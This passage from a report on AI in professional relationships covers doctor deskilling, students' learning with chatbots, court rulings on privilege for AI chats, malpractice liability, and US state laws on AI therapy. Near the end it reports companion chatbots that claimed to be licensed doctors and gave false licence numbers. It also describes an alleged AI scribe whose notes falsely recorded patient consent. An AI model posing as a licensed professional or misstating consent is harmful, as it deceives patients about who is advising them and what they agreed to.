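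At least two things could explain why the Norwegian and Polish results differ. The experienced Norwegian doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose skill. The Norwegian study also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, while in the trial that Sánchez reviews, the AI mainly helped doctors find small adenomas. If doctors had become worse only at spotting polyps under 5 mm, the Norwegian study would not have detected the decline.

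The study also included only thirteen doctors, and three of the inexperienced ones did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the results are statistically compatible with a true fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. After these two studies, deskilling in colonoscopy remains possible but unproven.

There is less evidence about diagnosis more generally. Sánchez reviews a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access hardly depended on the AI, and would probably have done better if they had relied on it more. Sánchez also describes studies of the opposite problem, relying on AI too much, in which people reading scans became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

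A patient may be better off with a good AI and a doctor who has lost some skill than with a more skilled doctor alone, as long as the AI is running. The lost skill matters if the AI goes down or the patient moves to a hospital without one. It also matters if the AI makes a mistake that the doctor would once have caught, and then the patient may never find out what went wrong.

### Practice that students skip

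A student who lets AI do the exercises may never acquire the skill, unlike a doctor who learned a skill and later lost it. This can happen even if the student breaks no rule about cheating.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without notes or AI. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with their usual materials, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a version that used guidance from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

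Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the usual-materials group during practice, but 17% lower in the exam. Students with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher than the usual-materials group during practice and about the same as that group in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought that both chatbot groups were doing very well.

The hint-giving version removed most of the harm, but even far higher practice scores did not lead to better exam results. In both groups, the practice scores measured what the student and the AI could do together. The students with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, so they had little reason to ask their teacher for help.

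The experiment took place in one school in 2023. GPT-4 got many of the problems wrong, which may have confused some students. A current model would make fewer mistakes, but students could also copy its answers with less risk of being wrong. The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment did not measure how much the students remembered months later.

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors are a partial counterexample, since practising with AI did not detectably harm their later work without it. They may have had more left to do themselves than the students who used the chatbot. The AI marked a spot on the screen, but the doctors still had to steer the camera, decide whether the spot was a polyp and remove it if necessary.

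Tutor CoPilot avoids the students' problem by giving the AI to the tutor. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial with about 900 tutors and 1,800 school students from underserved communities in the United States. While a tutor chatted with a student online, the AI suggested what the tutor might say next, such as a question that would help the student find a mistake. The tutor could use, edit or ignore the suggestion, and the student dealt only with the tutor.

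Students whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master the topic of a lesson. The gain was 9 points for students of lower-rated tutors. Tutors with the tool asked more guiding questions and were less likely to give away the answer, which is what the ordinary chatbot in Turkey did.

The students still had a human tutor and had to do the work themselves, so the tutor was the one who might come to depend on AI. The trial measured results only while tutors had the tool. The weaker tutors may have learned to teach better, or they may have read out good suggestions and would have returned to their old habits without them, much as the inexperienced Norwegian doctors lost most of their advantage. Researchers would have to take the tool away to find out which happened.

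### Depending on the company behind the AI

A client who depends on an AI also depends on its provider's plans. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists "vulnerability to product sunsetting" among the traits that can harm users, because the company may discontinue the product. The loss of GPT-4o upset many users. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which some users of the Soulmate app reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping when it shut down.

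The practical side of this problem matters more for professional relationships. If a clinic has replaced its triage nurses with an AI service and the provider doubles the price, the clinic can't quickly rehire and train nurses. Patients then depend on the clinic's contract with the provider, which they have never seen. Before the change, they depended on the clinic to employ enough nurses, which wasn't always certain either.

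An AI can also fail without anyone withdrawing it. Sánchez describes a system that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Routine use had not revealed how poorly it performed. Independent researchers tested it and found that, given one patient who would develop sepsis and one who would not, it would rank the first as higher risk only about 63% of the time, where chance is 50%.

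If many clinics depend on one model, a bad update could affect all of their patients at once. Individual doctors also make mistakes, but they don't all start making the same one on the same day. A good update would reach patients just as quickly as a bad one, which is an advantage over retraining thousands of doctors.

### People who had nobody to ask

So far, the comparison has been with a person who could have helped, but many users had no such person available. In the KFF poll, 19% of people who used AI for health information gave the cost of seeing a professional as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular doctor or couldn't get an appointment. Among those with incomes under $40,000, the figures were 32% and 25%. In the Gallup survey, 32% of recent users with incomes under $24,000 had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those with incomes of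 at least $180,000.

A person with no doctor may depend completely on a chatbot, because without it they would have nobody to ask. They may also gain the most from it. If the chatbot's advice to seek urgent care for a painful, swollen calf is correct, the patient is better off than with no advice, even if a doctor's would have been better. New dependence is a gain when the AI's help is better than what the person could otherwise have had and losing it later would leave them no worse off than before they had it.

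That second condition can fail. Someone who stopped looking for a doctor because the chatbot seemed good enough may have lost a place on a waiting list by the time the chatbot service closes. A health authority might also decide that a town with good chatbots needs fewer doctors, leaving some people unable to find one when they once could have. No study described here measured either effect.

The surveys don't show whether people without a doctor became healthier by using AI. In the Gallup survey, 22% of all AI health users said it had helped them identify problems earlier, but that is their own judgement. The UBC experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot would make isolated people less lonely, because the students in it had plenty of chances to meet others. Elizabeth Dunn, the experiment's senior author, thinks AI companions could be valuable to isolated people, including some older adults.

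Access to AI is unequal too. *Directional AI Advice* found that the effects were limited to patients who had the chatbot, and concludes that unequal access to such tools may lead directly to unequal benefits. A clinic could not assume that patients without AI would benefit just because their doctor had seen other patients who used it.

The same chatbot can replace a doctor for one patient, add to a doctor's advice for another, and be the only source of advice for a third. To classify its effect on dependence, an assessor would have to find out who else each patient could have asked.

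## What happens to professional duties when AI is involved

Professionals who use AI keep nearly all of their duties, though some become harder to carry out, but often nobody owes those duties to clients who consult AI alone. For example, a patient who gets a bad diagnosis from a doctor can sue, complain to a licensing board, and expect the doctor to keep the illness private. The patient can count on much less if the same diagnosis comes from a chatbot, perhaps because there was no doctor to ask.

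### Haupt's case for regulating the relationship

Haupt (2019), in *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, argues that lawmakers should start with the law that already governs human advisers. Clients lack knowledge they need for important decisions, and licensing, malpractice law, fiduciary duties and professional ethics exist to help them get good advice. Adding AI to the relationship doesn't change that purpose, so Haupt would keep the existing rules and fix any that stop working.

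The argument builds on the work of legal scholar Jack Balkin, who wrote that technologies mediate relations between people and often disguise those relations. If AI advice does harm, Balkin would ask what people did when they built, chose and used the system.

Rules on professional discipline are among those that need to change, because the threat of losing a licence can make a doctor more careful but has no such effect on a model. Haupt would therefore require professionals to be competent at using AI, and would put the new obligations on them rather than on the software. The rules for a model would depend on the relationship in which it is used, much as in a relational classification.

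The table follows five duties through the two situations:

| Duty | Without AI | When the professional uses AI | When the client uses AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | The professional | The professional, who must also check the AI | No professional; the maker may have to make a safe product |
| Loyalty | The professional | The professional, though the AI's maker may have other interests | Usually nobody |
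| Confidentiality | The professional | The professional, and the AI company by contract | The AI company, as far as its terms and privacy law require |
| Informed consent | The professional | The professional, but it is disputed how much to say about the AI | Nobody, beyond the terms of service |
| Answering for mistakes | The professional, and often an employer | The same people, and perhaps the maker | Perhaps the maker |

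### Care

Lawyers owe their clients competent work. The American Bar Association, the largest lawyers' organisation in the United States, explained what this means for AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. Lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and must check its output. How much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task.

The opinion is only advice, but judges punish lawyers who don't check. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a California lawyer who relied on inaccurate and fictitious citations in three filings in an insurance dispute. The judge barred the lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered payment of up to $10,000 towards the other side's costs. The clients therefore lost their lawyer in the middle of the case.

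Doctors owe a similar duty, and courts usually measure it against what the profession does. That standard may shift if AI becomes better than doctors at diagnosis, because diagnosing without AI could then be careless. Haupt considers this an old kind of problem. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, a court held tugboat owners responsible for losing barges in a storm that a radio would have warned the crews about, even though few tugs carried radios at the time.

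Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) worry in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that if the law pushes doctors to defer to a more accurate AI, too few doctors may eventually have the skill to notice its mistakes. The colonoscopy studies do not settle whether doctors lose skill in this way, but a legal penalty for disagreeing with AI would give them less reason to practise without it.

### Loyalty

A lawyer must put the client's interests ahead of the firm's. AI makes this harder when the firm bills by the hour, since faster work brings in less money. Formal Opinion 512 gives the example of a lawyer who spends 15 minutes entering information into a tool that drafts a document. The lawyer can charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the job used to take.

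The software a professional uses may also serve somebody else's interests. Practice Fusion, a medical records software company, agreed in 2020 to pay $145 million to settle US criminal and civil investigations. It had taken money from an opioid maker in return for on-screen alerts meant to increase prescriptions. The doctors still owed their patients loyalty, and may have believed they were providing it, while a drug company helped decide what appeared on their screens. An AI model that discusses each patient's case could steer a doctor in ways that are harder to notice than these alerts, which didn't need advanced AI.

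The professional therefore still owes the duty of loyalty, and now has to know something about how the AI's maker earns its money. A hospital or law firm that buys the tool can find this out more easily than a doctor with ten minutes per patient.

### Confidentiality, and what clients tell chatbots

Formal Opinion 512 requires lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering information about the case into a tool that learns from what users type. A standard sentence in the contract with the client isn't enough. The New York City Bar Association's Formal Opinion 2025-6 also advises lawyers to get consent for using AI to record and summarise conversations with clients.

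Clients can disclose their own secrets without anyone's permission. JD Supra's *Client Use of AI Creates Possibly Discoverable Information* notes that regulators have told lawyers for several years to be careful with client information, while clients increasingly use AI for legal research even after hiring a lawyer. In 2026, American judges had to decide whether the other side could read clients' conversations with AI.

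Two rules might protect them. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. The work product doctrine covers material that people prepare for a lawsuit, such as notes on strategy.

Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, claimed both. After learning that he was the target of an investigation, he used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write reports on how he might defend himself. Some of what he typed came from his lawyers, and he later shared the reports with them. FBI agents found about 31 of these documents when they searched his home.

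Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, ruled that prosecutors could read them. The judge gave three reasons why privilege did not apply:

- **Claude is not a lawyer.** Privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes fiduciary duties and can be disciplined.
- **The conversations were not confidential.** Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and to disclose them to others, including government authorities.
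- **Heppner wasn't using Claude to get legal advice.** His lawyers had not told him to use it, so what mattered was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims giving any. Rakoff called this a closer question, because Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them.

The reports did not become privileged when Heppner later sent them to his lawyers. Any privileged advice he had typed into Claude also lost its protection, as it would have if he had shared it with any other outsider.

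Judge Rakoff held that the work product doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking. He rejected the claim because no lawyer had asked for the reports and they did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time. He also suggested that if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent, and privilege could then have covered the conversations. Protection for the same questions to the same model could therefore depend on whether a lawyer had asked for them.

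Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) recommends that companies have lawyers oversee any use of AI in legal matters. It warns that the reasoning in *Heppner* also applies to some business products that let employees who aren't lawyers ask legal questions. An individual client with a modest budget may find it harder than a company would to pay a lawyer to oversee a chatbot.

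### Where the courts disagree

On the day Rakoff announced the decision in court, Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan protected a self-represented plaintiff's use of AI in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. According to Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work Product*, he reasoned that AI programs "are tools, not persons". If putting information into one gave up protection, almost nobody who drafts documents with modern software would have any.

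Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, reached a similar result in Colorado for a man suing his former employer without a lawyer. The federal rule for civil cases protects documents prepared "by or for another party or its representative", and contains no requirement that a lawyer be involved. Someone without a lawyer is both client and advocate, so denying protection would disadvantage them further.

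The judge also rejected the idea that people give up all privacy when a company stores what they type. Email providers store messages too, and their customers still expect privacy. Chatbots arguably strengthen this expectation, because they encourage people to confide in them. In any case, a litigant usually loses work product protection only by disclosing material to an opponent or making it much easier for an opponent to get.

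Dominguez Braswell distinguished *Heppner* because it was a criminal case and because Heppner had lawyers but acted without them. The first distinction is weaker than it looks because, to reach his conclusion, Rakoff expressly disagreed with *Shih v. Petal Card*, a civil decision that had protected material a party had prepared without a lawyer's direction. His reasoning therefore seems to apply to civil cases too.

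Some lawyers thought the second distinction made the rulings compatible. In May, Bressler's *The Warner and Morgan Courts Find a Pro Se Party's Conversations* (2026) called the three cases "easily harmonized". Less than two weeks later, a Texas judge issued a ruling that was harder to reconcile with *Heppner*. In *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, Judge Grant Dorfman protected the ChatGPT conversations of a businessman who, like Heppner, had a lawyer but used AI on his own. According to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026), Dorfman expressly rejected the reasoning in *Heppner*.

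ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* attributes the result to a Texas rule, which it describes as broader than the federal one because the Texas rule covers material developed "by or for a party". But the federal civil rule that Dominguez Braswell quotes is worded almost identically. The difference between *Tate* and *Heppner* seems to depend less on the wording than on whether the doctrine protects only lawyers or anyone preparing for court.

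JD Supra's *Still in the Blast Zone* points out that in *Heppner*, Rakoff found that the reports had never qualified as work product, so there was no work-product protection to waive. Foley & Lardner, however, describes the disagreement as one about waiver, meaning whether sharing material with AI gives up protection it already had. A chatbot with strict privacy settings might solve a waiver problem, but it wouldn't help a client whose lawyer had never asked for the work.

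The conflict doesn't extend to attorney-client privilege. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) notes that the Michigan judge did not address privilege, and Dominguez Braswell ruled only on work product. A client who reads that courts now protect AI conversations might wrongly conclude that talking to a chatbot is protected in the same way as talking to a lawyer.

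Opponents can also try to get the conversations from the AI company. In the New York case *Assini v Hayward*, Fischer (2026) blocked subpoenas to an AI provider for the prompts, uploads and outputs behind a self-represented defendant's court documents, according to National Law Review's *New York Court Recognizes Work-Product Protection for AI Prompts and Outputs* (2026). But ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that a federal judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations in its dispute with the New York Times and other publishers, though most of the users who wrote them had no connection to the lawsuit.

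These rulings all come from trial courts, so other judges are free to disagree. For now, a careful lawyer has to warn new clients not to discuss their case with a chatbot. Clients may see the warning as protection or as an attempt to keep them from getting a second opinion.

### Other people's secrets

Judges have agreed more readily that litigants must protect confidential material they receive from the other side. Dominguez Braswell made the Colorado plaintiff name any AI tool he had used with his former employer's confidential information and barred him from entering such information into mainstream chatbots. Dorfman ordered the Texas plaintiff to disclose which documents exchanged in the lawsuit it had shared with ChatGPT.

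The newest case concerns an AI agent that worked on a person's own computer. Alan Tillman, who was defending himself against a trademark claim by Airbnb, kept Airbnb's confidential files on his hard drive. A court order required him to certify certain safeguards in writing before submitting such files to an AI tool. He told Airbnb's lawyers that "nothing has been uploaded," but he had given Codex, an OpenAI agent, access to the folder containing the files, and he conceded that AI had reviewed an expert's report in it.

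In December 2026, Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving an AI agent access to a folder counted as submitting the files in it (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). She barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material but refused to ban AI from the whole case. One safeguard was that he could delete the files from the AI tool, but Tillman said that he could erase his own folder and couldn't vouch for the provider's backups.

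A lawyer or doctor who uses an AI agent on an office computer owes confidentiality to every client or patient whose files the agent can open, but may be unable to check what the agent's provider keeps.

### Informed consent and recorded consultations

Doctors must tell patients about a treatment's risks and alternatives before starting it. About half of US states base this duty on what a reasonable patient would want to know, and the others base it on what a reasonable doctor would disclose. Neither standard clearly requires a doctor to mention AI. In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the law professor Glenn Cohen argued that existing law generally does not make doctors liable for failing to mention AI that helped them reach a recommendation.

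This fits the view of the Belgian patient who compared the doctor's AI with a plumber's tools, but not of the one who wanted to know that AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. Under the patient-based test, the answer could change with more evidence about what patients care about. The doctor would still owe the explanation, but might struggle to explain a system they can't inspect.

Privacy laws may require permission to record a consultation even if the recording has no effect on treatment. In November 2025, Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a hospital system in San Diego, alleging that an AI scribe had recorded his appointment without his consent. He says he found out only when he read his medical notes. According to the complaint, the notes stated that he had been told about the recording and had agreed to it, which he denies.

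If that is true, the AI recorded a conversation without the patient's consent, and his medical record then contained false evidence that he had consented. This could happen without anyone intending it, if a standard sentence appeared in every note and a hurried doctor signed without reading it. Some of the Dutch GPs who tried a scribe usually skipped the explanation to save time. A doctor who did the same in California, where everyone in a confidential conversation must agree to a recording, could cause the clinic legal trouble.

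The scribe's maker may be liable too. California law treats a company that only supplies a recording tool differently from an outsider who listens in. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), which concerned AI in customer service calls, a federal judge let a lawsuit proceed because Google allegedly could use the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it did. Other judges have required evidence that a company actually used the recordings. A doctor who hasn't read the contract with the scribe's maker would give patients the same explanation whether or not the company could use their recordings for its own purposes.

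### Who answers for a medical mistake

To win a malpractice case, a patient generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused harm. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies this test to doctors who follow or ignore AI.

Suppose the usual dose of a drug is 10 mg, and an AI recommends 40 mg for one patient. If the doctor gives 40 mg and the AI was wrong, the unusual dose may harm the patient, and the doctor may be liable. If the doctor gives 10 mg and the AI was right, the patient may also suffer, but the doctor is probably not liable because they followed normal practice. A doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits should therefore use AI to confirm what doctors already do, even though the largest benefits might come from its unusual advice.

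Doctors who follow unusual AI advice may be less likely to be held liable by a jury than the legal rule suggests. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge doctors who had received treatment advice from an AI. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more reasonable if they accepted the advice. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave doctors no comparable advantage.

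Jurors judge professionals more harshly for ignoring a correct AI warning. In an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues (2025), *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, people considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When AI had also missed it, 50.0% sided with the patient who sued, compared with 72.9% when AI had caught it. The radiologist's mistake was the same in both versions, but in the second there was a record of what someone else might have seen.

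Participants in both experiments read short summaries without sitting through a trial or deliberating with other jurors, so the percentages are a poor forecast of real verdicts. The results still give doctors a reason to defer to AI when they disagree with it, or at least to write down why they didn't.

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors who choose to use AI are responsible for how they respond to its recommendations. Patients could also sue the hospital or the AI's maker. Haupt suggests that product liability may suit AI better as it becomes more autonomous. A design is defective under one test if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, and under another if a safer design would have been worth its cost.

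Both tests work poorly for a model that makes mistakes, but fewer than doctors do. A patient harmed by one of its rare mistakes may be unable to name a better design, and the doctor may have behaved reasonably in trusting it. The patient would then have nobody to hold responsible, even though most other patients had benefited.

### What teachers owe students

Teachers owe students reasonable supervision, fair marks and some privacy, but usually not a fiduciary duty of loyalty. American courts are reluctant to overrule academic judgements, and generally reject lawsuits that blame a school for poor teaching. If an AI grades an essay unfairly, the student will therefore usually have to appeal within the school.

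The teacher or school is still responsible for the grade, but a student's appeal does little good if nobody can explain the grade. A teacher who pasted in a chatbot's comments instead of reading the essay can't say why the argument failed and can only defend the comments after the fact. Federal law also restricts how schools share student records, so a teacher who puts essays with students' names on them into a personal chatbot account may breach a privacy duty even if the grade is unaffected.

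### When no professional is present

Haupt's approach works well for the cases above because each involves a lawyer, doctor or teacher who can be held to a standard. In 2019, when AI rarely gave advice on its own, Haupt thought licensing the supervising professional was enough for the time being. By 2026, a third of Americans were using chatbots for health-related reasons, so a large share of the advice people get now comes from AI without a professional supervising it.

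Haupt proposes that regulators license unsupervised AI in advance. This could suit an AI with one job, such as the one in Utah's program for renewing prescriptions, since examiners could test it on doses and drug interactions. A general chatbot is harder to license because the same model might explain a lease, a rash and a tax form, and it isn't clear which profession's exam it should have to pass.

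Strict licensing could also hurt people with no other adviser. If a company responded by blocking medical questions, patients without doctors might lose their only source of medical advice.

For now, disclaimers let AI companies avoid the question of what professional duties they owe users. In *Heppner*, Claude's statement that it could not give formal legal advice counted against the user's claim to privilege. The same statement may help a provider argue that it owes users none of a lawyer's duties. A user can therefore get what looks very much like legal advice without the confidentiality or accountability that normally comes with it.

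### Should AI companies owe loyalty to users?

One solution, which Balkin proposed in the 2010s, is to treat companies that collect personal data as "information fiduciaries", with duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty towards their users. These duties would be narrower than a doctor's. A social network would not have to warn users about their health, for example, but it could not use their personal data to manipulate them.

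Proposals for "digital fiduciaries", including Erickson's, extend this idea to AI that advises people or acts for them. A company would have to design its AI to be loyal to users, as well as promise loyalty. For example, an assistant that searches for a loan for a user could not rank lenders by the commission they pay, and one that remembers a user's debts could not tell an advertiser about them.

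Haupt doubts that professional advice needs the new category, arguing that an AI that does a doctor's work should have a doctor's duties because the work is medical. Frank Pasquale, whom Haupt cites, similarly argues that the maker of a diagnostic device should meet the standards of the physician the device replaces. This approach is simpler for a diagnostic device, but Balkin's idea covers more of what a general chatbot does, including giving advice that falls outside any profession.

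Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). A company's directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If the company makes more money by keeping users online or selling access to them, its directors cannot serve both shareholders and users. Khan and Pozen compare such a company to a doctor who treats patients for free and earns a living by letting others market products to them, and few people would expect that doctor to stay loyal to the patients for long.

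In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), Balkin replied that shareholders can expect only profits made within the law. Directors may not poison a river to raise the share price, and if the law required loyalty to users, they could not betray users for profit either. Private hospitals also have owners who want profits, yet their doctors owe duties to patients.

The reply shows that the two duties can coexist in law, but the professions have been less confident about mixing them. Most US states forbid nonlawyers from owning law firms, partly because outside owners might press lawyers to put profits before clients. Many states restrict corporate control of medical practices for a similar reason. Legislators who worry about investors in a ten-person law firm have at least as much reason to worry about investors in an AI company with a billion users.

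A company's legal form gives users only limited protection. OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance. A fiduciary duty to users would give them a right to sue, which might be its most useful feature.

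How much the conflict matters also depends on how a company makes money. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and leaves if the advice is bad gives the company some reason to be loyal. Advertising weakens that incentive. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026, while promising that they would not influence its answers. Under a duty of loyalty, users could sue the company if it broke that promise.

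Even a perfectly loyal company would owe its loyalty to the user, who may be only one of the people in a relationship. When an AI drafts a doctor's replies, the user is the doctor, and the patient who reads them has no claim on the company. When a man asks a chatbot about a fight with his wife, loyalty might require the chatbot to tell him that he was wrong, because that is in his interest, but the company would not have to consider how the advice affects her.

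## Laws that already depend on the relationship

Lawmakers have been slow to require AI companies to be loyal to their users, but since 2024 they have passed narrower laws that depend on the role an AI plays in someone's life. Under these laws, the same model can be legal as a homework helper, restricted as a companion and illegal as a therapist. *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's survey of official texts, counted 18 laws on AI therapy and companion chatbots in 16 US states by late October 2026, and no federal one.

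### AI as a therapist

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, is the strict model that other states have copied. It applies to anyone who provides, advertises or offers therapy to the public, and it defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. A licensed professional must conduct the therapy, so a company can't offer an AI therapist on its own.

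The act also limits what licensed therapists can do with AI. They may use it for scheduling, billing and notes, but they remain fully responsible for the results. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients, and they must approve any treatment plan it produces. Before using AI with a recorded or transcribed session, they need the client's written consent to that particular use, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. The act's list of licensed professionals leaves out physicians, so its effect on psychiatrists is unclear.

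Religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy are exempt. The state's professional regulator can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, but the act gives clients no right to sue. Nobody seems to have reported a penalty so far.

Illinois bans chatbots from acting as stand-alone therapists, even if they do better than human therapists in every trial. A bill to exempt clinical research from the ban went back to the House Rules Committee in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5003* (2026).

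The act's definition of therapeutic communication includes reassuring someone in distress, but only "in a clinical or professional setting". A therapist therefore can't let an AI comfort a client between appointments, though the act may allow a general chatbot to send that client the same words. It is less clear whether the therapist may edit and send a comforting reply that AI drafted, because the act allows AI to generate recommendations that a therapist approves but also limits AI to support tasks that involve no therapeutic communication.

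Other states use different triggers, as Moen's survey shows:

| State | What triggers the law | Main rule | Penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | AI that poses as a therapist or doctor, or that a company programs to provide mental health care | Companies may not offer it, and clinicians may not use AI in direct care | Up to $15,000 |
| Utah | Mental health chatbots | Legal, but they must disclose that they are AI, and companies may not sell what users type | Up to $2,500 |
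| Tennessee | Advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional | Nobody may make the claim | $5,000 |
| Rhode Island | Therapy through internet-based AI | A licensed professional must conduct it | No dollar amount |

Utah also bars companies from using what people tell the chatbot to target adverts, which is close to the loyalty Balkin wanted from companies that hold personal data. A company that files a safety policy with the state gets a defence if the state takes action against it.

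Colorado and Maine also passed restrictions in 2026, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). Totals vary because people disagree about what counts as a ban. For example, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) includes Tennessee, whose law only covers what companies claim about their product.

Newsday reported that some apps have blocked users in states with bans, while others have changed nothing and are waiting for the law to become clearer. Many of the laws don't cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT, because their makers don't market them as therapy. People who lose a specialised app may switch to a general chatbot. No published study seems to have checked whether they do, or whether any of them see a human therapist instead.

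In August 2026, California's legislature passed a bill that, like the Illinois act, based its rules on the relationship but was more flexible. The bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), would have let AI hold therapeutic conversations without a professional's approval if the Food and Drug Administration had cleared the AI for that use and it met federal privacy rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September.

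### Messages from the clinic

California's AB 3030 (reproduced in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030*) took effect in January 2025 and applies when a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The notice must come at the start of a letter or email, throughout a chat or video, and at the start and end of a phone call. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

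Any message that a licensed provider has "read and reviewed" is also exempt. The imaginary clinic must give the notice when the AI answers patients alone, but not when the doctor reads the AI's draft before sending it. The law doesn't cover the second opinion a patient gets at home, because the clinic didn't send it.

The exemption makes sense if the purpose is to catch medical errors, since a doctor who has read the draft can correct a wrong dose. It works less well if patients also need to know who wrote what they are reading. If a doctor has reviewed an AI-drafted apology, the Californian patient who gets it will see no note like the one on John's, and may take the warmth in it for the doctor's own.

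Patients can't see whether the doctor read the AI draft. If a doctor sends it unread and without the notice, the clinic has broken the law, but only the doctor knows. State medical boards handle violations by physicians, and hospitals and clinics face the usual penalties for licensed facilities. Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI* (2024) reports that the boards expected to set up a complaint process but had given no date. There seem to be no published figures on how many clinics comply.

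A second California law, AB 1979, goes further. It forbids clinics and hospitals to let AI independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a professional licence. They must also take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians can still use their own judgement when an AI advises them. Newsom signed it on the day he vetoed the therapy bill, and GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) notes that most such bills take effect the following January. Under the law, a Californian clinic probably could not copy Utah's prescription pilot, even with the same software and error rate.

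AB 1979 protects a clinician's freedom to disagree with the AI, but it doesn't require the clinician to stay skilled enough to know when to disagree.

The law also extends one professional duty, confidentiality, to some AI companies. Under California's medical confidentiality law, a business that offers a "health care chatbot" for managing health information, or for diagnosis or treatment, will count as a healthcare provider. This gives clients who consult AI alone some of the protection a professional would owe them, though it adds no duty of care or loyalty. The law covers only chatbots that companies market for health, so someone who describes symptoms to a general chatbot may not get this protection.

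### Chatbots that claim a licence

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, extends the rules on professional titles to AI. Developers and deployers may not let a system use words that falsely imply a licensed human is providing care, and professional boards can enforce this. In April 2026, the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903* (2026) reported that serious concerns about chatbots claiming to be licensed doctors and psychologists remained "despite recent legislation".

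In *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, White (2026) reports the same problem. Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave the reporter a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when asked. The state had sued Character.AI the month before over similar behaviour. In some of the tests, the reporter first had to write a description to create the doctor. Users who do this are unlikely to believe the licence is real, but those who pick a ready-made psychiatrist from a menu might.

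Existing laws may be enough to stop this, since a false licence number is deceptive whether a person or a program gives it. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports that state attorneys general are relying on older consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws.

Title rules also don't regulate the rest of the conversation. A chatbot that never calls itself a therapist can still ask about a user's childhood every evening. Users who confide in a chatbot may lose the confidentiality that Illinois law gives to what a client tells a licensed therapist, as Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 showed. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the company held users' private conversations about mental health with characters posing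 as therapists and doctors. A coalition of 40 attorneys general asked for protections in any sale.

### Teachers and lawyers

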